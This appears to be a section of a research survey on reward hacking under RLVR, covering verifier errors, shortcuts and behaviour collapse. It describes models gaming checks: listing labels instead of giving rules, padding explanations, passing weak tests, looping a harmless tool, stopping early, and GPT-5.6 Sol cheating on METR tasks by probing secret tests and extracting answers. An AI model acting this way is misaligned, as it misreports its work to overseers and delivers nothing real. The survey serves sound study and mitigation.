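When a verifier accepts a wrong answer, RLVR reinforces that answer exactly as if it were correct. The feedback loop that lets a common solution crowd out a rare one therefore applies to these hacks too, and it can either spread or suppress them. In the toy policy above, solution A started at 30% and solution B at 10%. If B were a hack, its share of the accepted answers would fall from 25% to 4% by the time the policy passed the verifier 99% of the time. If A were the hack instead, its share would grow from 75% to 96%.

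On a single prompt, a hack displaces the correct answer if it starts out more common. This is unlikely on problems the model often solves and quite likely on problems it almost never solves.

### From one accepted error to a habit

The verifier described earlier accepts an uncoloured graph. Suppose that on a large graph, the model finds a valid colouring 0.1% of the time and gives this empty answer 1% of the time. A group of eight rollouts then contains an empty answer about 8% of the time and a valid colouring less than 1% of the time. If a group contains one empty answer and seven rejected ones, GRPO gives the empty answer the same large advantage as it would give a lone valid colouring. The update makes the empty answer more probable, so it appears in more groups and is reinforced more often.

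This growth is slow at first and then fast. Under the average Dr. GRPO update, with steps of size 1, the empty answer starts at 1% of the answers and makes up only 2% after 25 steps. It reaches 10% after about 47 steps and 50% about seven steps later.

The hack then spreads to other prompts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. An empty answer is the same for every graph, so an update that makes it more likely on a hard graph also makes it more likely on easy ones, where it would otherwise have disappeared. If the verifier also accepts it on the easy graphs, training on them reinforces it further.

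Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this process makes reward rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted rollouts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the model is correct p(1 − q) of the time. Correctness falls while reward rises when

p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

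The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers are hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more answers. Suppose p starts at 0.50 and q at 0.20, so the model is correct 40% of the time. When p rises to 0.60, correctness improves to 42% if q rises to 0.30, but drops to 36% if q rises to 0.40.

They also give a condition for q to grow at all. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the directions in parameter space that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Then q grows when

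(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. The first term can have either sign, and is positive if learning to give correct answers rather than rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. In a policy with one logit per outcome, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the hacks' share grows only when q exceeds one half, which is the single-prompt rule above. Shared parameters move this threshold. In one of Moya and colleagues' simulations, the hacks' share grew from a starting value of 0.3, and correctness first rose and then fell.

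Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of all the answers were correct. The experiment shows how strongly GRPO can reinforce a hack, but not how a hack first appears, because the researchers had already fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks.

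### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a hack that nobody had planted. In its inductive reasoning task, the model sees descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier runs the rule on the trains and checks the labels, so it also accepts an answer that just states that train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound, without giving a rule.

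They expose such answers by checking each one again with the objects renamed. Train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while colours and other attributes stay the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but a list that mentions train0 fails because no object now has that name. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check (extensional verification) but fails the renamed one (isomorphic verification). The test needs only the model's final answer, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

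Each model answered 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Solved in the hardest quarter | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumed | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 13 |
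| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | no | 2–7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three others | presumed not | 0–14% | 0 |

Some models listed the eastbound trains openly. GPT-5 once presented such a list as a rule, saying that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal the shortcut. However, they saw only the final answers, and a model could also write the list this way because the task asks for a rule.

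The comparison between models is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but two of the three OLMo models had this training and took no shortcuts. The GPT models are only presumed to have been trained with RLVR. Nearly three quarters of the shortcuts came from GPT-5 nano alone, so the overall rise in shortcuts with task difficulty mostly reflects that one small model. Comparisons within a model family are more informative. OLMo-3 took no shortcuts, while OLMo-3.1, which had a longer run of RLVR, took 13. GPT-5 mini took more shortcuts at higher reasoning effort, although it also solved many more of the hard tasks properly.

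The causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps. One copy used the original verifier and the other used the renaming verifier, with everything else the same. In the copy trained with the original verifier, the original and renamed scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

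The divergence was late and sharp, as one would expect if a rare answer had to become common enough to matter. The score for genuine rules stopped improving but did not collapse, so this run is milder than the one in which correctness fell to 2.2%. The comparison covers only one run per verifier on one kind of task, but because only the verifier differed, it is good evidence that the reward caused the shortcuts.

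### Does training inherit hacks or amplify them?

Other results suggest that RLVR tolerates a faulty verifier. Zhang (2026) reports in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that Plesner and colleagues (2026) flipped verdicts at random and saw little loss in performance with up to 15% noise. Random errors mostly cancel out. If a verifier wrongly rejects 15% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 15% of incorrect ones, a correct answer earns 0.85 on average and an incorrect one 0.15. The difference shrinks from 1 to 0.70, which slows learning, but correct answers still earn more.

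A weak test suite makes a different kind of error because it accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. One version used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used a separate set of about a hundred. In five 400-step runs of each version, the model trained on the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new problems, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points.

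Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward by passing the weak tests but failed the stricter ones, and confirmed a real bug in 48% of them. But the share of such programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong outputs. Two other small models gave similar results. Zhang interprets this to mean that training selected errors the model already made, rather than teaching it to exploit the tests.

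Theory partly supports this view. At the endpoint of training with a KL penalty, described earlier, a prompt's accepted answers, including hacks, keep the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. But practical training takes gradient steps on shared parameters, often with little or no penalty. Under those conditions, hacks become more common in experiments by Helff et al. and Moya et al., and in Countdown-Code, a testbed discussed later.

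Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, propose an explanation for the disagreement: what matters is how many prompts share the same error. Suppose a model passes the verifier half the time, and it sometimes gives a certain wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts that answer, its advantage is +0.5, and where the verifier rejects it, −0.5. If the model samples it equally often everywhere and all prompts affect each other equally, the pushes add up. For an answer accepted on 10% of prompts, the total is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.4, so training suppresses it. For one accepted on 90% of prompts, the total is +0.4. In general,

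net push on the wrong answer ≈ u − V

where u is the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts it and V is the average pass rate. Since V rises during training, a widely accepted hack can grow early and shrink later. A hack that works on every prompt never meets this opposition.

To test this, Li and colleagues built a problem small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters multiplied pairs of single digits. On each of the 64 prompts, the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong answer, and the experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Before RL, 12.8% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over prompts. After RL, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt and 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all of them.

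The second figure is not clear evidence of amplification, because one of the ten runs had collapsed and the median was 11%, slightly below the starting value. The result was clearer in other settings, such as GRPO with groups of eight, where the share of wrong answers fell by 10 percentage points when the error was local and rose by 66 points when it was universal. Hacking was higher for widely shared errors at every learning rate at which training converged, but whether it rose or fell overall depended on the learning rate. When each prompt got its own copy of the network, so that prompts could not affect each other, hacking no longer depended on how widely the error was shared.

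The number of prompts on which the verifier accepts a wrong answer only roughly predicts whether training will reinforce that answer, because the model may give it more often on some prompts than on others. In a further experiment, where the model gave the chosen wrong answer about equally often on all prompts, training suppressed it even when the verifier accepted it on half of them. A more exact predictor is the share of the model's total probability for the wrong answer that falls on prompts where it earns a reward, adjusted for how strongly the prompts affect each other.

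This explanation fits several of the results. Zhang's wrong programs each exploit a gap in the tests for one problem, whereas listing labels works on every train problem and copying the hint works on every digit sequence. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Li and colleagues' account predicts that training should suppress isolated errors, but Zhang found that they stayed level. The studies also differ in model size, training length and task, and Li and colleagues planted their wrong answers before RL. They call the reconciliation a hypothesis because nobody has measured the degree of sharing in the language-model studies.

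The two positions therefore conflict less than they appear to. Random errors mostly slow learning, and an error confined to one problem gives a model little to generalise from. Errors are dangerous when they reward the same simple strategy across many prompts.

### Measurements against a known true reward

The colouring example showed that the reward alone does not reveal hacks. Moya and colleagues prove that the rest of the training record doesn't either. They compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. If the verifier gives the same verdicts in both, the prompts, rollouts, rewards and gradients are also the same, so no monitor that uses only these can tell the cases apart.

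In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true reward is always known. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. The model must explain a decision by naming the features responsible. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to try them all and find every smallest set of features that determines the decision. The true reward is high when the model names the relevant features and leaves out the others.

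They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this exact reward and with several flawed versions, and scored every rollout with the exact verifier. Before training, they also measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. The model's true score started at 0.731. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from two runs.

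| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks whether the named features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks for missing features, ignores superfluous ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
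| Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows never penalise an extra feature, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late rollout, it named eight features when only three determined the decision. In the first run with the sufficiency check (second row), the verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Padding works on every prompt, so it is the kind of shared error that should grow under Li and colleagues' account.

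Checking only the decision had the worst selection error but did less damage. Almost every rollout already gave the right decision, so the rewards in a group were all equal and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Random misreading did considerable harm at 15%. That error rate applies to each of ten features and corrupts about 80% of all rollouts, so it is not comparable to the noise level tolerated above.

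Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten runs with a different implementation, two model families and various settings. The damage relative to the exact reward was positive in all ten runs and exceeded two standard errors in seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original setup, and none of the explanations they tested accounts for the difference. The verifier's flaw predicts what kind of failure occurs better than how large the failure is.

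A verifier can miss more when a task includes images. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards. The first scored only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusal. The second also checked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third added keywords describing the image. A much larger model judged which outputs were hacks, such as refusals of harmless questions or answers with invented visual details.

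| Share of outputs judged to be hacks | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and refusal | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| With answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| With answer and image keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but with the simplest reward, the judge still found 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse than those from before RL. Adding image keywords to the reward increased hacking at every size, because a model can mention an object without looking at it. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues instead used a model to judge the visual evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the opposite results to how reliable each check was, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

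Yao and colleagues also try to separate hacks that RL creates from those it inherits from the earlier supervised model. They look only at prompts where the RL model earned more reward than the supervised model, and in several settings they find a higher rate of hacks there than overall. This shows that gains in reward often went to bad answers. RL may not have created these hacks, though, because the supervised model's answer to the same prompt may also have been a hack. The fall in judged quality compared with the supervised model is better evidence that RL caused new harm.

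### What testing a verifier before training can catch

False acceptances are common in the tests that developers use. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Many such errors are ordinary software bugs that developers can look for before training.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests verifiers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray wrote wrong answers of known types and ran them through deliberately buggy verifiers and stricter versions of the same verifiers. The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong maths answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls (structured commands to other software) and 56% of the wrong programs. The stricter versions accepted none of them.

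Specific repairs removed most of the errors. The maths verifier had accepted any answer whose first number was right, and requiring a clearly marked final answer cut false acceptances from 83% to 23%. For tool calls, checking argument values helped most, cutting false acceptances from 75% to 37%. The code verifier had accepted programs that only printed the expected text. Checking the value that the program returns cut false acceptances from 55% to 26%, and hidden tests removed the rest.

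A stricter verifier can withhold reward from correct answers that it fails to read. Math-verify, an existing open-source checker, accepted all ten test cases in which the right number appeared somewhere in the text but was not properly marked as the answer. A stricter alternative rejected all ten, but it could read only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify.

Ray's experiments used optimisers that chose among prepared answers, and did not train a language model. In maths, one optimiser reached an average reward of 0.967 with 15% of its answers correct. This shows that an optimiser can use reward feedback to find a bug when an answer that exploits it is already available. Fuzzing of this kind catches the mistakes a tester thinks of, but it may miss an unexpected strategy such as listing the trains.

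Zhang's audit instead samples 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and marks those that pass the weak tests but fail the stronger ones. The resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of false reward each problem later produced during training. This method finds errors that nobody had thought of, provided the model already makes them and a better verifier is available for comparison. A sample of 16 would usually miss a hack that appears once in a thousand answers.

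It also matters which verifier errors are fixed, not just how many. Li and colleagues gave a model two kinds of hack, one that worked on every prompt and one that differed from prompt to prompt. They then repaired the verifier in two ways that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared hack left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the prompt-specific ones, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so it did not reflect this difference. A useful audit would therefore check whether the same wrong strategy passes on many prompts, as the renaming test does for lists of trains.

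### Cheating by current models

Errors in a verifier also distort evaluations of finished models. METR (2026), an independent tester of AI systems, used software tasks to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it submitted intermediate solutions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

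The estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. Counting them as failures gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It also does not say that RLVR caused the cheating, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

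Learned hacking may affect more than the tasks where it is rewarded. MacDiarmid et al. (2025) found that models that learned to hack during realistic RL training went on to misbehave more broadly. Both Zhang and Li et al. cite this result, but Zhang doubts that it carries over directly to weak test suites. A wrong program that passes three tests usually looks like an honest attempt, whereas the broader misbehaviour seems to depend on the model learning something recognisable as cheating.

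## How long or rarely needed behaviour disappears

A shortcut can displace a better method even when the verifier is always correct, because RLVR reinforces whatever the verifier accepts most often, and a procedure with many steps has many chances to fail.

### Ten steps against a shortcut

Suppose an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a command line, can solve a task in ten tool steps, each of which works 95% of the time. If failures are independent and the agent cannot repair them, all ten steps succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a shortcut, such as guessing the answer from memory, passes the verifier 70% of the time, it earns more reward on average than the ten-step procedure, even though each step is reliable.

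Let x be the share of rollouts that use the procedure. In the softmax model from earlier, with one logit for each method, the procedure loses ground at the rate

d/dt log(x / (1 − x)) = −2 × (0.70 − 0.60) × x(1 − x)

The right side is always negative, so the procedure's share falls wherever it starts. From 50%, it falls to 10% after about 66 steps of size 1. When solutions are equally rewarded, the more common one takes over, but here the less reliable method declines even if it starts out more common.

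GRPO also gives the agent poor guidance on which step to fix. Exactly one step is faulty in 79% of the failed attempts, but all ten steps get the same negative advantage.

Training can reverse the outcome by making the steps more reliable. The ten-step procedure matches the shortcut when each step succeeds 96.5% of the time, while a twenty-step procedure would need 98.2%. If the agent learns to notice a failed step and retry it once, the ten-step procedure succeeds 98% of the time. But the agent can improve at the procedure only while it still uses it, so it has to make these improvements before the shortcut replaces the procedure.

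Losing the procedure can also limit the agent's success rate. Suppose the shortcut always works on 70% of tasks and never on the rest, while the procedure works 60% of the time on all of them. An agent that picks the better method for each task succeeds 88% of the time. If the agent cannot tell the tasks apart, the shortcut is the better choice overall, at 70% against 60%, so training moves the agent towards always using it and succeeding 70% of the time.

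### Behaviour needed on one prompt in a hundred

Some behaviour is needed only occasionally, such as checking for a backup before deleting a file. Suppose 1% of training prompts require it. With 32 prompts per step, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 72% of steps contain no such prompt. If the model succeeds in 10% of rollouts on these prompts, 19% of their groups of 16 rollouts contain no success and so produce no update. Only 23% of steps then train the behaviour directly, while every step includes updates from other prompts that change the same parameters.

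A slight bias in those other updates is enough to cancel the direct ones. Suppose the behaviour is needed on 1% of prompts, where it raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, and lowers the rate by half a point elsewhere because an extra step can go wrong. If all prompts affect each other equally, the push in favour is 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005 and the push against is 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495. This applies Li and colleagues' calculation for shared wrong answers to a useful habit.

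A language model can learn to use a behaviour only on the prompts that need it, which weakens this interference. The interference could still make a rare behaviour disappear, but its strength in practice depends on how much the prompts have in common. The disappearance would also be hard to notice, because average accuracy would drop by only 0.6 percentage points if success on the rare prompts fell from 60% to zero.

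### An agent that reviewed slides instead of making them

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to make business presentations. The agent had 14 tools and up to 35 turns to research a topic, plan the presentation, write the slides and finish. The reward for each turn was the change in the presentation's quality score, plus 0.01 if the tool call succeeded or minus 0.02 if it failed. Finishing successfully earned a bonus of 0.1. One tool, review_deck, reported on the slides without changing them, and it always succeeded.

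After 200 training steps, the agent completed 95.8% of 48 test assignments with an average quality of 0.724, compared with 70.8% and 0.544 for the untrained model. By step 300 it completed none. It took two useful actions and then called review_deck for the remaining 33 turns. At step 1,000 it called review_deck on all 35 turns and made no slides, but received a reward of 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total.

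The training reward kept rising throughout the collapse:

| Training steps | Mean training reward | Presentation quality at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | |
| 100–149 | −0.933 | |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | 0.724 |
| 200–249 | −0.593 | |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | 0 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | |
| 500–1,000 | −0.08 to −0.13 | 0 |

Testing showed that the varied rewards around step 300 came from leftover behaviour of the original model. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam had first taken the variation as a sign of healthy diversity.

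The collapse has three proposed causes. The KL penalty had a weight of zero, so nothing held the agent near its original behaviour. The bonus rewarded the use of a tool that carried no risk. Each group also had only two rollouts, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation turned any difference between their rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. A rollout that was ahead by 0.01 therefore got as strong a push as one that was ahead by 1. All three causes are plausible, but their relative importance is unknown because the collapse occurred in a single run and no further runs changed one cause at a time.

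Penalties for failure may have mattered more than the small bonus. In training, an output that the environment could not read earned −2 and a failed tool call −1, and the average reward never rose above zero. A tool that fails 5% of the time loses about 0.05 per call on average, so its improvement to the presentation must earn at least that much to compete with review_deck. The agent seems to have settled on the safest action at each turn, even though the long sequence needed to complete a presentation would have earned more over a whole episode than the 0.35 from reviewing.

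### Terminal agents that stopped early

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. In an early experiment with the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, they gave partial credit:

reward = 0.5 × (share of tests passed) + 0.5 × (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0)

Under this rule, an agent that passes eight of ten tests and stops earns 0.40. Suppose going further either completes the task, for a reward of 1, or breaks something and leaves only four tests passing, for a reward of 0.20. Continuing raises the expected reward only if the chance of success is above 25%, so a weak agent does better by stopping early. With an all-or-nothing reward, stopping at eight tests would earn nothing.

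The agent's training reward and its score on separate tasks of the same kind rose, but its performance on outside benchmarks fell and its outputs became shorter. Yao, Pang and colleagues examined the runs and concluded that the agent had mostly learned to satisfy some of the tests and then declare the task complete. Faulty tests may have contributed, since they had not yet filtered out tasks with weak verifiers.

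This agent had started from narrow supervised training on about 13,600 example runs, mostly from two datasets. When the researchers instead started from about 78,000 examples covering a wider range of skills and kept the same RL setup, performance on the outside benchmarks improved, even with partial credit. They suggest that a model with the skills to solve the tasks has less need for shortcuts. In the example above, a more skilled agent is more likely to exceed the 25% threshold.

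The diverse dataset was also nearly six times as large, so this comparison can't show whether variety or quantity reduced the hacking. In a second experiment, the researchers separated the two by cutting the diverse dataset to a random 13,600 examples, the same size as the narrow one, and ran RL on filtered tasks. The two starting models performed about equally well before RL, but the one trained on diverse data performed substantially better afterwards. Variety therefore helped the agent benefit from RL, but its separate effect on early stopping remains untested because the second experiment measured general performance rather than hacking.

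With the full diverse dataset, filtered tasks and a repetition penalty, RL raised the average score on four benchmarks from 12.5 after supervised training to 19.4. The original model scored 5.7. The penalty subtracted 0.05 from the advantage of any turn whose command and output were both very similar to those of an earlier turn. This rule would probably have penalised the slide agent's loop.

In the same study, agents rewarded for checking their work before finishing checked more often but did not perform better overall, so a reward can keep a behaviour common without improving results.

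### Skipped reasoning and unused tools

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives no direct reward for the reasoning before it. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, studied this in multiple-choice medical questions, following an earlier experiment called Med-RLVR. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in a marked section, followed by an answer. In one example, the model used the reasoning section only to state that ketotifen eye drops were the best treatment for a man's itchy, watery eyes. In another, it put its reasoning outside the marked section.

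Bin Tarek and Beheshti added penalties for both behaviours and trained two models with three billion parameters each on 1,000 questions. The Qwen model's rate of violations fell from 23% to 5% on familiar types of question and from 45% to 20% on a different test. The Llama model's rate fell from 11% to 6% on the first test but rose from 32% to 36% on the second. Each test had only 200 questions. They measured violations with the same kind of rules they had used for the penalties in training, so a model could also lower its measured rate by evading the rules.

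Skipped reasoning was also a small part of the problem. In a breakdown of responses without the penalties, 13% broke the format, mostly by misplacing text, and at most 1% gave the answer without reasoning. The study therefore gives an example of how reasoning can disappear, but little evidence that this happens often.

The evidence is much clearer for visual tools. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to zoom in on images and select video frames while answering questions. After supervised training on these tools, the model used them in about 55% of its rollouts. Ordinary RL, which rewarded only correct answers, reduced this to zero within 240 steps. Without the supervised training, tool use started at about 20% and also fell to zero.

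Su and colleagues describe a "learning trap". The model was better at reasoning in text than at using its new tools, so using them led to more failures. Many training questions also did not require the tools. The model therefore used them less, got less practice, and remained unreliable at using them.

The tools were worth keeping. Su and colleagues added a bonus for rollouts that used them whenever the rate of use fell below a target:

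bonus = α × max(target rate − current rate, 0)

For example, if tools lower accuracy by 10 percentage points, the target is 30% and α is 1, the bonus offsets this disadvantage once tool use has fallen to 20%. The bonus shrinks as use recovers. In the actual run, tool use fell for about 50 steps, stayed level for about 150 and then rose to around 80%, as the model became good enough for the tools to improve accuracy. Average performance on four visual benchmarks was 70.1 before RL, 75.0 after ordinary RL and 77.5 after RL with the bonus. Ordinary RL raised scores on all four benchmarks, but the model abandoned tool use, which could have raised them further.

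The bonus created its own shortcut for a model whose supervised examples had not included recovery from mistakes. The model called the tools, ignored their error messages and answered from text alone, which earned both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer.

Later work reports related problems with tool use. *Look Less, Reason More* (2025) describes how models trained with RL to use visual tools commonly either overuse zoom or avoid it completely. To fix this, it compares rollouts that must use the tool with rollouts that cannot, and rewards the model for using it where it helps. In *Pixelis* (2026), a bonus for exploration alone made tool use more frequent but less coherent, with the model hopping between tools. Adding a reward for coherent sequences and a light penalty gave better results.

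### Forgetting other skills and losing other methods

These losses seem to conflict with evidence that RL forgets less than supervised training. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method on mathematics, science questions and tool use, one task at a time. They tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks, including ones for general knowledge, common sense and programming. As RL improved performance on the new task, the benchmark scores hardly changed, even without a KL penalty. Supervised training reached similar performance on the new task only with much larger drops in the benchmark scores.

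Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to RL training on the model's own answers, since outside examples can pull a model toward unfamiliar behaviour. In a further test, a method that trained only on correct answers freshly generated by the model behaved like GRPO, while one that learned from both good and bad outside examples behaved like supervised training. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

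Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with a seven-billion-parameter multimodal model that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles. The other three columns show how much it forgot.

| Training | Jigsaw puzzles | Locating objects (RefCOCO) | Reading documents (DocVQA) | College-level questions (MMMU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| RL | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Supervised, answers only | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
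| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| Supervised, correct rollouts from RL | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

The choice of examples strongly affected how much supervised training preserved. Training on correct rollouts collected during RL preserved most of the old skills, though it still caused more forgetting than RL. Zhang and colleagues used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04 in their RL runs, so unlike Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, theirs do not show what RL preserves without such a penalty. RL was also far slower, taking 27,360 steps compared with 400 to 4,100 for the supervised runs.

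The comparison also depends on when supervised training stops. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tested models on tasks unlike those they were trained on. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score peaked at 55.3 during supervised training and fell to 51.1 by the end of it. Subsequent RL recovered most of the loss, raising the score to 54.6. In their experiments with a card game, RL helped only if the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training tasks. RL without supervised training could make performance on unfamiliar tasks worse.

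All three studies measure whether a model can still do other tasks, but not whether it keeps several ways of doing the task it is trained on. The visual-tool model lost that variety. A model can stop zooming in on images and still keep its score on a general knowledge test, and its accuracy on image questions may even rise.

Staying close to the original model in KL divergence also doesn't guarantee that an alternative survives. In the toy policy with solution A at 30% and solution B at 10%, the closest policy that never fails keeps the 3-to-1 ratio and has a divergence of log(1/0.40) = 0.92. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of log(1/0.30) = 1.20, so eliminating B adds only 0.29. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL converges to the closest successful policy, but their proof treats training as repeated refitting to the policy's own accepted answers. Under the ordinary gradient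 steps calculated earlier, the ratio of A to B grew to 24 to 1.

None of these studies varied how many training prompts required a particular behaviour, so they give no direct evidence on rarely needed behaviour. In the nearest test, Yao, Pang and colleagues used RL to train a terminal agent on only two of eight subject areas, debugging and systems. Its success rate on separate tasks from all eight areas rose from 32.3% to 49.2%, compared with 53.9% after training on all eight. Performance improved in every area left out of training, including security, where it rose from 21.9% to 46.9%.

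This result is evidence against the idea that RL generally erases whatever its prompts do not cover. But the habits that help with debugging, such as inspecting files before acting, also help with security tasks, so the areas left out still benefited from training. A behaviour that helps on 1% of prompts and gets in the way on the rest would not benefit in this way. The researchers also had a model label 60 skills in the agents' runs before and after RL, and rare skills tended to stay rare. This suggests they did not disappear wholesale, but a correlation across skills can't rule out a modest decline in all of them.

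To test the rare-prompt argument, an experiment would have to vary the share of prompts that need a behaviour and measure the behaviour separately on those prompts. It takes about a hundred such prompts to distinguish a drop from 60% to 40% from chance. If 1% of tasks need the behaviour, that means roughly 10,000 randomly chosen test tasks, and the terminal-agent test had about 300.

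## Supervised losses on the model's own verified solutions

A supervised loss can train a model on a correct solution that has stopped appearing in its rollouts, which RLVR alone cannot do. These solutions can come from the model's own earlier rollouts, because the verifier has already identified the correct ones. Self-imitation learning, which Oh, Guo and colleagues proposed in 2018, applied this idea before RLVR by training an agent to repeat its own past decisions when they earned more reward than it had estimated.

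Developers have added a cross-entropy loss on the model's own correct answers to RLVR in two main ways. Some train on the correct rollouts in the current batch. Others store an example of each solution mode that the model finds and keep training on these examples. Only the second method protects rare solutions, because it trains on all the stored examples equally.

### How the two losses treat a rare solution

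Take the toy policy again, with solution A at 30%, solution B at 10% and failure at 60%. A supervised loss pulls the policy towards the mix of answers in its examples. The push on each logit is

push = share of the examples − current probability

In a large batch, 75% of the correct rollouts are A and 25% are B. A supervised loss on these current successes pushes A up by 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45 and B up by 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. These pushes have the same 3-to-1 ratio as the policy gradient's 0.18 and 0.06, so the loss does not protect B. They also equal the average pushes from MaxRL, which divides the advantage by the mean reward.

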